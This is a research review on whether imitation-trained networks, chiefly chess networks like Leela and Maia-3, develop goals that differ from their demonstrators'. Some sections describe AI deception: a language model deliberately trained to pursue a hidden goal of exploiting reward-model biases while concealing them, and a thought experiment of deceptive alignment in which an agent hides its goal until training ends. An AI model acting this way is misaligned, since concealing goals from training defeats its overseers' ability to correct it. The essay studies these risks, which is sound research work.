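Training is also an optimiser, since it searches for weights that give a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion used in training the *base objective*. If the trained network also searches by an explicit criterion, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and its criterion the *mesa-objective*, or learned objective. Developers specify only the base objective, which in imitation training is to match the demonstrator's choices.

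They also define a *behavioural objective*, the objective a perfect observer would infer from a system's behaviour alone. Every system has one, even if it is only "behave like a bottle cap", so having one is not evidence that a system has an aim.

The definition of an optimiser requires both search and an explicit objective, which may be too strict. Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of mesa-optimisers, although nobody has found an explicit objective function in the brain. They acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

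### Four ways a chess network could favour good moves

The criterion could be spread through many heuristics. In the knight sacrifice, one part of the network might favour moves that leave the enemy king without escape squares, another might favour rooks on open files, and a third might penalise losing a piece. Together they favour the sacrifice when mate follows, but no part represents winning. Engineers would have to change many weights to make this network play for a draw.

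Jenner expects any search inside Leela to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics. Such a search could compare lines of play without representing "win the game" anywhere.

Alternatively, a network could hold an explicit goal that researchers could swap for another. A conventional chess engine scores checkmating the opponent as a win. If a programmer reverses that score, the same search will look for the fastest way to lose. A network with an explicit goal would have a small set of activations or weights that plays the same role as the engine's score, and after researchers edited it, the network would pursue the new goal as skilfully as the old one. Jenner thinks it "quite unlikely" that Leela has such a component, although his team did not look for one.

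A network might also model the demonstrator's goal to predict their moves. Suppose a player leads a match by a point and needs only a draw in the last game. A network that predicts this player well might infer the goal from earlier moves and predict a queen exchange, even if it has found a risky line that wins. For a player who needs a win, it would predict the risky line. In both cases the goal belongs to the player, and the network uses it to predict moves, much as Maia-3 uses a player's rating.

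Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require something similar to human judgement, including motives for choosing one option over another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a language model that infers what a type of person would want and then writes text that enacts that goal. The text can still have the effects of a real goal.

Finally, a network could have a goal that none of its demonstrators had. Suppose every training example comes from a won position and shows the fastest mate. The network could learn to search for the line that ends the game soonest, which gives the demonstrator's move in every example. But in a lost position, it would look for the quickest way to get itself mated.

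These possibilities can overlap. A network's own goal could be explicit or spread through heuristics, and the same network could also model the goals of the players it imitates. Jenner wrote that his team could not tell from its results whether Leela is really trying to win or pursuing something that usually goes along with winning. He was reasonably optimistic that researchers could find out, but thought it would take a lot more work.

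An explicit goal may matter less than this suggests. A commenter on Jenner's post pointed out that researchers who could read the later actions in a plan might recognise a harmful plan without finding the goal behind it. Jenner agreed but doubted that the method would transfer easily. In chess, researchers know the rules exactly and can usually work out the right reason for a move, but in realistic settings they may not know for certain why a system did anything.

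### A maze network that heads for an edited target

A few experiments have located something like a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 area in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner.

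To find out what determines whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues examined 5,000 mazes and the "decision square" in each, where the two routes separate. Using three distances, including the one from the decision square to the cheese, they could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was 71.4 per cent accurate. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows.

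About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels register where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that depth to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese worked better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also encode its position.

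Mini and colleagues describe the goal as retargetable, but this edit changes only where the network registers the cheese and leaves whatever makes it go to cheese unchanged. This is more like giving a person false directions than changing what the person wants.

### A language model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues traced a hidden goal in a language model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have one. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit some of these biases, and penalised it for mentioning them.

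The model also began to exploit biases it had learned about only from the documents, such as a preference for poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents the biases. It was active in all 100 short user-assistant dialogues, whatever the subject, but in only one of 100 when the same text lacked the dialogue format.

Suppressing this feature and several related ones lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to about 12 per cent. In another test, the model had just listed some law schools. Of 50 sampled continuations, 42 per cent contained an instruction to call the emergency services and 56 per cent contained an instruction to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6 per cent and zero.

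The same bias features therefore influence several behaviours, including some that the model was never directly trained to show. Separate habits would not easily explain this, but the model had also learned habits. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "chocolate", mostly because of pathways from cooking to chocolate that don't involve the bias features. Suppressing those features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

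Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the model compares possible answers by the score they would get, so it may not be an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The model was also deliberately trained to have its goal, so the study does not show how often such goals arise by accident.

### Goals that come from the prompt

More recent work on language models has mostly located goals that the user supplies. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which learned to predict text and then to follow instructions. Each prompt listed two to four programming tasks, such as checking a list of strings for palindromes.

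The researchers found 122 attention heads whose outputs encode the task the model will do next. Three tokens before the model started a task, the researchers could convert these outputs into a description of the task that was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Another language model judged the descriptions and gave credit for partial matches. When the researchers took the heads' outputs from the model's processing of a Python program and inserted them while it was processing a C++ program, the model usually carried out the Python program's task in C++.

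Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task list and compares it with the code written so far. It does not seem to carry its goal from one token to the next. To test their proposal, they made a wider set of 250 heads read the task list from another prompt, and the model switched to that prompt's next task about 94 per cent of the time. They also replaced the heads' queries, which determine what the heads attend to, with those from a run in which more tasks were complete. The model then skipped ahead to the task the researchers had predicted about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for random heads.

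This is the closest anyone has come to finding an explicit goal that researchers can swap. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that some philosophers would not call it a goal, because it is not a single state that lasts until the task is complete. A larger limitation is that the goal comes from the user, and the experiment does not explain why the model follows a task list at all.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid. Probes located that square to within two squares on average. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the blurred map that the probes decoded, which suggests that many of the mistakes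 came from poor information rather than a different aim. But patching one layer at a time, at the tokens the probes had read, did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses what the probes found.

In grids with a key but no door, the model also tended to move towards the useless key. It picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The behaviour could be a habit or a weak competing goal.

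*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to this line of research, arguing that networks do not encode goals directly because the same goal can take many forms. In its supporting experiment, a classifier given the weights of up to 1,000 small networks could not identify which of two tasks each had learned. The small networks were themselves linear classifiers, which do not plan or act, so the result hardly counts against experiments that change behaviour by editing activations. But it does suggest that a goal found in one network may look quite different in another.

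### The argument for worry, premise by premise

None of these networks acquired a goal of its own through imitation alone. The argument that one could do so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Imitation can produce a network that plans internally.
2. A network that plans selects among its options by some criterion.
3. Training fixes that criterion only on the examples.
4. The criterion may therefore differ from the demonstrator's in other situations, with competent planning behind it.

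The most detailed reply is *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which answers six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Several of its points apply here.

**Imitation can produce internal planning.** One reason for doubt is that developers spend far more computation on training a network than on running it. As Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, it is then often more efficient for training to find good heuristics than to build a network that searches. They offer a simple model of when search is worth it. Let P be the total optimisation that training can apply, in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates left. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each requiring a different policy, and that building a network able to do x bits of search costs f(x) bits of training. Each situation then receives

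$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Adding one more bit of search is worthwhile if it takes fewer than N bits of training, where N is the number of kinds of situation. If it takes 1,000 bits, for example, there must be more than 1,000 kinds of situation. Chess and ordinary text have far more than that, but many of their situations share features, which makes heuristics more useful than the model assumes. The experiments on base language models are better evidence for the premise, because they show that prediction alone can produce planning, though so far only over short distances.

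Planning requires a criterion for choosing among plans. If that criterion is only a sum of heuristics, the network may have no single goal that could be wrong. The heuristics can still push it consistently in an unwanted direction, as the maze network's preference for the corner does, but they are less likely to support long plans in unfamiliar situations than a single goal would be.

Cohen and Hutter make a different objection. A planning routine needs a goal as an input, and an imitator has a use for such a routine only when it simulates a person's planning, so the goal it receives is that person's. They add that computing a plan does not carry it out. A routine might work out which emails to send to get computers manufactured, but no computers will be made as a result unless something sends the emails.

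This second point offers limited protection, because other programs do carry out the outputs of chess networks and language-model agents. The first point is stronger. Those outputs are predictions of the demonstrator's next step, and they serve the demonstrator's goal as long as the network has inferred that goal correctly. This is a good reason to expect the network to model the demonstrator's goal instead of having a separate goal, although nobody has shown that existing networks plan this way.

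**Training constrains the criterion only on the training examples.** Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data. It would be cumbersome for a network to act like a human in most contexts and optimise for something else in a few. Varied data also rule out many alternative criteria. But a criterion that gives the demonstrator's move in every example adds nothing to the training loss. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It could learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and only a maze with a blue door would reveal which it had learned.

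Ruling out every alternative goal becomes harder as the intended goal becomes more complicated. If describing a goal takes 20 bits, there are about a million shorter descriptions (2²⁰ − 1), and the training data would need a counterexample for each one that training could reach more easily than the intended goal. A substitute may also take less computation to pursue. People, for example, avoid pain without working out how an injury would affect their chances of having children.

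**In unfamiliar situations, a network may still plan competently but choose plans by a different criterion.** It may also simply perform badly, like the chess transformer on boards full of knights. The maze network, however, could find its way through a new maze to the wrong place. It learned from reward, and there is no equally clear case from pure imitation. An imitator can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own errors. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that a single mistake can lead to completely different events.

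Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more extreme possibility, which they call *deceptive alignment*. Imagine an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid as often as possible in five rounds, while training rewards corner A. Training can change the agent only after the first and second rounds. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B in the remaining rounds, it reaches B three times. An agent that understood this would hide its goal until training was over.

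Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation training would gradually remove such an agent. Some part of the network must already compute what a human would do, and the hidden agent is useful during training only when it lets the network output that answer. A constant could do the same, so training would tend to repurpose the agent's weights. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, and note that Hubinger and colleagues' examples of deception involve reinforcement learning, not imitation.

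This objection is convincing when a goal adds nothing to a network that already imitates accurately. It does not apply to the network that learned to end chess games quickly, because its unintended criterion produces the demonstrator's moves, and training would strengthen that criterion.

Cohen and Hutter argue mainly that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. That makes extreme outcomes less likely under pure imitation but leaves room for smaller differences in aim. The argument also applies to few current systems. As Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, the leading language models are trained with reinforcement learning on top of prediction. Developers penalise these models for moving too far from the original predictor, but they argue that this safeguard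 is unreliable.

### Why ordinary behaviour cannot settle the matter

All four kinds of chess network can play the same moves in positions like their training examples. The table shows what each might do after training only on won positions.

| What guides the network | Won position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate heuristics | Fastest mate | Checks and captures with no consistent purpose |
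| An explicit goal of winning | Fastest mate | The most stubborn defence |
| A model of the player's goal | Fastest mate | Whatever this player would probably do |
| Its own goal of ending the game | Fastest mate | The quickest way to get mated |

More games from won positions do not help an observer tell whether a network aims to win or to end the game soon. Suppose the observer considers "win" four times as likely as "end the game soon". Each observed move multiplies these odds by the move's probability under "win" divided by its probability under "end the game soon". If the mating move has a probability of 0.9 under both aims, the ratio is 1, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after 1,000 such moves.

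Now suppose that in a lost position the network plays a move that allows immediate mate. If this has a probability of 0.01 under "win" and 0.9 under "end the game soon", the odds become

$$4 \times \frac{0.01}{0.9} \approx 0.044$$

or about 22 to 1 in favour of "end the game soon". One move in the right position is worth more than any number in the wrong ones, although a blunder could also come from poor heuristics.

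The same difficulty arises in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and an agent that earns reward when the lamp is on. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants light will behave identically. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects agents by what they do, so the delay doesn't help select one over the other.

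An observer could in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone by choosing better situations to test it in. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh to this effect, but it assumes that the observer can design the environments and that the agent sees everything, maximises its goal perfectly and generalises perfectly to each new environment. Language models do not meet these conditions.

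### What a deciding test needs

To learn whether imitation produces a separate aim, researchers would have to start with a network trained only by imitation, on data they know completely. They could then work out which criteria fit every example and build situations where those criteria favour different moves, like the decision squares in the maze. The chess network trained on won positions would suit this test because lost positions are easy to set up.

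The network also has to remain competent in the new situations, or a mistake could pass for a different aim. A few quick losses would be weak evidence that the network aims to lose. Evidence would be much stronger if it repeatedly found sequences of several moves that force an unwilling opponent to mate it, since unrelated heuristics would rarely combine to do that.

To distinguish a network's own goal from its model of the demonstrator's, researchers could train it on games by players with different goals, each labelled with the player's identity, and then change the label while keeping the position the same. If the outcome the network plays for changes with the label, it is probably modelling the player. A preference that stays the same under every label, and that none of the players had, would be evidence that the network has a goal of its own.

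Researchers should then check the behavioural evidence by editing the supposed goal without changing how the network represents the board. The single-activation edit in the maze did not achieve this. The whole plan, including the later moves, should change to fit the new goal, while random edits of the same size should have no such effect. If the edit fails, the goal may still exist but be spread too widely to change in one place, as Jenner suspects of Leela.

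A departure from the demonstrator is not enough to show that a network has an aim. When Leela computes a winning sacrifice in a middle layer but then plays another move, a habit of caution could explain the change as well as an aim.

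## When a network departs from its demonstrator

Sandmann and colleagues (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) found thousands of chess puzzles in which the winning move is Leela's first choice in a middle layer but not in its output. They call these *forgotten puzzles*. Leela's policy network learned to copy a tree search, so it fails to imitate the search when it picks a move the search would reject. How it fails may indicate whether the network chooses moves by a different criterion from the search.

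### How Leela loses a solution

The researchers read Leela's preferred move after each layer by leaving out what the later layers would add. Playing strength rises with depth, from an Elo rating of 993 after layer 5 to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13, and 2268 for the complete network. The last layer adds about 600 points.

A strict set of forgotten puzzles started from the filters that Jenner and colleagues had used to find positions that probably require look-ahead. The correct first move had to rank first after some intermediate layer but not in the output. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50 per cent probability once the earlier moves had been played, to ensure that it could follow the winning line after the first move. The set contained 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the filters and that Leela solves.

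In one of them, Black wins by sacrificing a rook on g4. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, of the sacrifice and of two rook moves that give up no material and become more probable than the sacrifice.

| After layer | Rook takes g4 | Rook to f1 | Rook to h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 88.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 86.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 13 | 61.0 | 16.9 | 5.0 |
| 14 (final output) | 12.1 | 40.4 | 23.0 |

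Stockfish rates the sacrifice as worth about six pawns to Black and the other two moves as roughly equal.

This example is typical. The winning line includes a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and most of the correct moves are checks, captures or both. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Almost half of the winning lines end in mate, and about half of those are mates in two.

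A move can also rank first in a middle layer for reasons other than look-ahead. In one forgotten mate in two, the winning move is a queen capture that already has a probability of 62.9 per cent after the first layer. Leela's early layers tend to favour captures, so the network may not have found the mate. After layer 13, the correct move ranks first in only 43.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

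Look-ahead does not seem to fail in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on them and found much the same pattern as in solved puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the solved set. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

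Patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move in most cases. The researchers counted look-ahead as present when this effect was larger than 95 per cent of the effects of patching a random square. By that standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test.

The researchers also tested whether the solution in the middle layers depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. When they cut the single connection in head L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's square, the correct move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 5.8 per cent when they cut the strongest other connection to the first move's square. When they also cut the matching connection in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4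 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the control.

These figures are lower bounds, because the information can travel by other routes. They are good evidence that Leela sometimes works out a winning line and then plays something else, but not that it does so in all 8,648 puzzles. In some, the early preference for the right move may have come from simpler features.

### What the search would have played

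To test whether Leela was copying its caution in these positions from the search, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had produced Leela's training data. On average, the search put 93.1 per cent of its visits on the winning move, which received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. Leela's median probability for that move was 15.9 per cent.

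The researchers also calculated the cross-entropy loss against these visit shares, for the full network and for the reading one layer earlier. A lower loss means a closer match to the search.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Loss after layer 14 | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The last layer raises the loss by about 0.5 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by about 0.5 on solved ones. There are nearly three times as many solved puzzles, so by a rough calculation the last layer lowers the average loss over both sets by 0.23. Training aims to reduce the average loss, so it can produce a layer that raises the loss on thousands of positions if it lowers the loss on more. Sandmann and colleagues add that these positions most likely never occurred in training.

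In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of the result is better for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it plays. This seems at first to contradict its choice of move, but it may not mean that the network identified the winning move and rejected it.

However, Leela makes those estimates in separate forward passes, with the move already on the board. Its average estimate of the winning chance rises from 21.6 per cent in the puzzle position itself (compared with 63.0 per cent in solved puzzles) to 75.6 per cent once the winning move has been played. In the rook example, it rises from 4.5 to 97.9 per cent. So during the pass in which Leela chooses its move, neither of its outputs reflects the win.

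A small search is often enough to correct the choice, because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice. When limited to 8 positions, Leela's engine plays the right first move in 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles. This rises to 92.0 per cent with 128 positions and 99.1 per cent with 2,048. The search succeeds sooner if it takes its initial move probabilities from layer 13, but it does slightly worse on the solved puzzles when the limit is low.

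### Steering against safe play

Since Leela mostly replaces sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned leaning towards safe play. To measure it, they used the hand-written formulas for king safety and threats in Stockfish 8. For each layer they calculated

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr)$$

Here c(s) is a formula's score for the current position, c(s_m) is its score after move m, and π(m) is the probability the layer gives to that move. Suppose a layer gives a probability of 70 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30 per cent to one that worsens it by 30. Then Δc is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5, so the layer's moves slightly improve king safety on average.

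Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and creating threats. The late layers put more weight on protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The steering experiment described earlier shifted Leela's activations after layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, which raised its score on ordinary puzzles to 92.4 per cent. The same shift recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, at the strength the researchers had chosen using the ordinary ones.

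This is strong evidence that a leaning towards safety contributes to the failures, but the push does more than restore lost solutions. With the push, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. Leela had no earlier solution to restore in these cases, so the push must also make forcing moves more attractive in general. That helps with puzzles because the answer is often a forcing move, but it can also do harm. Among the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the push fixed 519 and spoiled 129.

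In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution survives the last layer's attention heads, and only the feed-forward network after them removes it. Pushing the activations towards exposing the opponent's king as early as layer 2 worked almost as well on ordinary puzzles. About three quarters of the resulting gain still appeared in the last layer, so the early push seems to work mainly by weakening what that layer does.

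### A copying error, a habit or a different criterion

The forgotten puzzles are copying errors by definition, because the search would almost always play the winning move. A general bias against sacrifices could explain these errors. Most sacrifices in ordinary games lose material for nothing, so a layer that lowers their probability will usually bring Leela's choices closer to the search's. In the rare position where a sacrifice wins, the same adjustment can outweigh the line Leela has computed.

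It would matter more if Leela had acquired safety as a separate criterion that competes with winning, much as the network in the previous section's example learned to end games quickly. Three observations count against this.

The moves that replace the sacrifices are often unsafe by Leela's own estimate. It puts Black's chance of losing at 73.6 per cent after the rook moves to f1 and 0.2 per cent after the sacrifice. A player who wanted above all to avoid losing would choose the sacrifice. This argument is limited because Leela makes these estimates only after the move, and a network could favour safe moves but estimate their safety badly.

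The last layer also does not oppose sacrifices consistently. In the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues studied, it raises the probability of the winning move from 33.2 to 70.7 per cent. Across the solved puzzles, it raises the median probability of the winning move from 46.9 to 79.5 per cent. A rough rule about which sacrifices tend to work could explain why the layer helps in one sacrifice and hurts in another, which a fixed preference for safe outcomes would not obviously explain.

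Finally, a criterion in the relevant sense would guide planning. The experiments on forgotten puzzles trace look-ahead along the winning line. Nobody has shown that Leela also looks ahead along the line it actually chooses, to check that the line is safe. It may simply favour certain kinds of move.

The data therefore fit best with a habit that usually serves the demonstrator's purpose but defeats it in a few positions. They do not rule out a weak preference for safety, partly because the measure of safety comes from another program and covers only the immediate effect of a move. The researchers do not know how the last layer implements the leaning. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one network. They point to related findings in language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers before misleading examples or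 a tendency to agree with the user change the output.

### Predicting stronger and weaker players

Leela's demonstrator can almost always supply a better move in these puzzles. Maia-3's demonstrators are people, and copying a weak player well means copying that player's mistakes. Maia-3 takes the player's rating as an input, so Litman could study how the same weights produce weaker and stronger play.

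In the ablation experiment described earlier, he combined the effects of silencing each attention head on a move's logit into a centre of mass:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} m_\ell}$$

Here m_ℓ is the total effect of silencing the heads in layer ℓ, one at a time. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this depth increased by 0.88 of a layer for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 of a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It increased at each of the 18 steps in rating for all four pieces.

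The average depth can rise without any computation moving to a later layer. Suppose a head in layer 2 always contributes 0.6, while a head in layer 5 goes from contributing 0.2 to contributing 1.0. The average depth rises from 2.75 to about 3.9. Litman found something like this in Maia-3. One head in layer 2 had roughly the same effect on forks at every rating. The effects of two deeper heads on knight forks grew fourfold to eightfold, and at 2500 these heads accounted for 30 per cent of the total.

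Maia-3 does, in one sense, adjust its computation to the player it is predicting, because changing the stated rating changes which heads affect the move. At low ratings, the network also seems to leave some deeper heads mostly unused for the fork, rather than working out the strong move in full and then replacing it with a weaker one. The experiment cannot exclude the second possibility, because a head could compute something that later layers do not use at low ratings.

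Litman's results are much weaker evidence that Maia-3 follows the player's reasoning. Quiet moves also depend on deeper heads at higher ratings. Blunders do too, by 0.21 to 0.32 of a layer, even though they become less likely as the rating rises. The network's growing confidence in good moves therefore cannot be the whole explanation. These shifts also suggest a general change in how the network processes a position, on top of the larger change for forks.

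If a higher rating made Maia-3 calculate further ahead, the shift should be larger for longer combinations. Litman compared the winning move in each puzzle with the network's best other move in the same position. The winning move's extra shift was 0.15 of a layer for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, and the differences between these values could be due to chance. Sacrifices showed no clear extra shift. Litman notes that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise, and his result is in the same direction, but deeper layers in the network do not correspond to later moves in the game.

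More than half of the increase for knight forks occurs between ratings of 700 and 1100, where players are mostly learning to notice simple tactics. This is consistent with the network adding specialised pattern detectors for stronger players. The main results come from one network with 23 million weights, and the centre of mass excludes its feed-forward layers. The rating describes only skill, so the experiment does not test whether Maia-3 can represent players with different goals.

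### Playing better than the players in the data

A network can also depart from its demonstrators by outplaying them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict the text of Lichess games played by humans rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks trained with the 1000 and 1300 limits reached ratings of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

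Zhang and colleagues attribute the networks' stronger play to how a program picks a move from their probabilities. This is a simpler explanation than the networks having learned to pursue winning more effectively than the people they copied.

Suppose there are k players, and f_i gives the probabilities with which player i chooses each move. A perfect imitator learns their average:

$$\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i$$

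If the program samples moves from this average, its expected result in a given set of positions is the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best player's result.

The program can instead sample at a low *temperature*. In the usual method, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose every player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and divides the other 60 per cent equally among three mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the imitator also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.1, it plays it 99.7 per cent of the time:

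$$\frac{0.4^{10}}{0.4^{10} + 3 \times 0.2^{10}} \approx 0.997$$

The low temperature works like a majority vote. The players agree on the good move more often than on any one mistake, so the vote removes most of their mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues' networks exceeded their players' ratings only at low temperatures, as this explanation predicts. For the network trained on players below 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The average chance of winning after a move rose by only about 2 percentage points, but the gains were much larger in a few positions, as one would expect if lower temperatures mainly help the network avoid occasional blunders.

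The network trained on players rated below 1500 did not outplay them. The moves played in common positions varied less in its training games, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left fewer individual errors to cancel out. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of a player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of a player rated 2000.

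Voting helps only when people make different mistakes, a condition that *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) also states. If every player in the example fell into the same trap 60 per cent of the time, a program at a low temperature would fall into it almost every time. Similarly, in the forgotten mate in two described earlier, Leela gives the winning queen capture a probability of 35.99 per cent and a pawn move 36.12 per cent. A program that always plays the most probable move misses the mate, while one that samples would find it about a third of the time.

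*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes two other ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. It can follow each expert in the area where that expert is strong, or combine pieces of knowledge that no single expert had all of. Neither requires the imitator to have a goal of its own. Zhang and colleagues say their results show only the removal of errors and provide no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not find.

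### Training Leela to win without search

Miłosz and colleagues changed the training goal itself. They took BT4, the larger Leela network, and continued its training by having it play against itself without search. After each move, the method compares the network's estimates before and after:

$$A = (1 - v(s')) - v(s)$$

Here v is the estimated chance that the side to move wins, plus half the estimated chance of a draw. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so 1 − v(s′) gives the new estimate for the player who just moved. Training makes the move more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

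The smaller network's estimates for the rook sacrifice on g4 show why this might correct the answer to a forgotten puzzle. Its value for the position is 0.16 before the sacrifice and 0.99 after it, so A is 0.83. For the rook move to f1, A is about −0.02. Trying the sacrifice once is enough to push the network strongly towards it.

It must keep trying such moves for this to work, and a network in training can quickly settle on a few favourites. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered plausible:

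$$\beta \sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

If the original network gave a move a probability of 30 per cent and the new one gives it 3 per cent, that move adds 0.30 × ln 10 ≈ 0.69 to the sum. The factor β, usually 0.01, sets the weight of the penalty.

They compared this with two alternatives, each run for the same 2,000 steps. One rewarded the network for spreading probability over all legal moves. The other dropped self-play and trained the network directly on the solutions to other puzzles. The table gives the percentage of new puzzles solved and the change in playing strength without search.

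| Training after imitation | All puzzles | Puzzles rated 2400 or higher | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Self-play, keeping plausible moves | 94.9 | 62.7 | +12 |
| Self-play, spreading over all moves | 94.9 | 62.3 | −6 |
| Puzzle solutions | 96.8 | 68.0 | −258 |

The changes in strength from self-play are small, with a margin of about 8 points either way. A version that kept plausible moves but sampled at a constant temperature gained 17 points. The two self-play rows have almost identical puzzle scores, although only one version became stronger.

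Self-play mostly corrected near misses. The original network chose the wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 puzzle positions, and in 71 per cent of those the right move was its second choice. Training with the penalty corrected 1,595 of these errors, including 41 per cent of those where the original network had given the right move a probability above 30 per cent, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5 per cent.

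Miłosz and colleagues had conjectured that training on game results would restore winning moves that a late layer suppresses. The pattern of corrections fits this conjecture, but the measurements covered only the network's output, not its layers, so the improvement could have arisen elsewhere in the network. The result is also weak evidence about whether BT4 has an aim that conflicts with winning. Rewarding wins changed many close choices, as expected if the errors came from habit, but 2,000 training steps may be too few to change a more firmly established preference.

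A high puzzle score does not guarantee strong play in full games. The version trained on puzzle solutions solved far more tactics than any other version but lost 730 of its 1,000 games against the original network. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to training on a fixed set of positions that differ from those the network reaches in its own games. Another possible cause is that training on puzzles biases a network toward winning combinations, which most positions in a real game do not contain. In those positions, the caution that makes Leela fail its forgotten puzzles may be useful.
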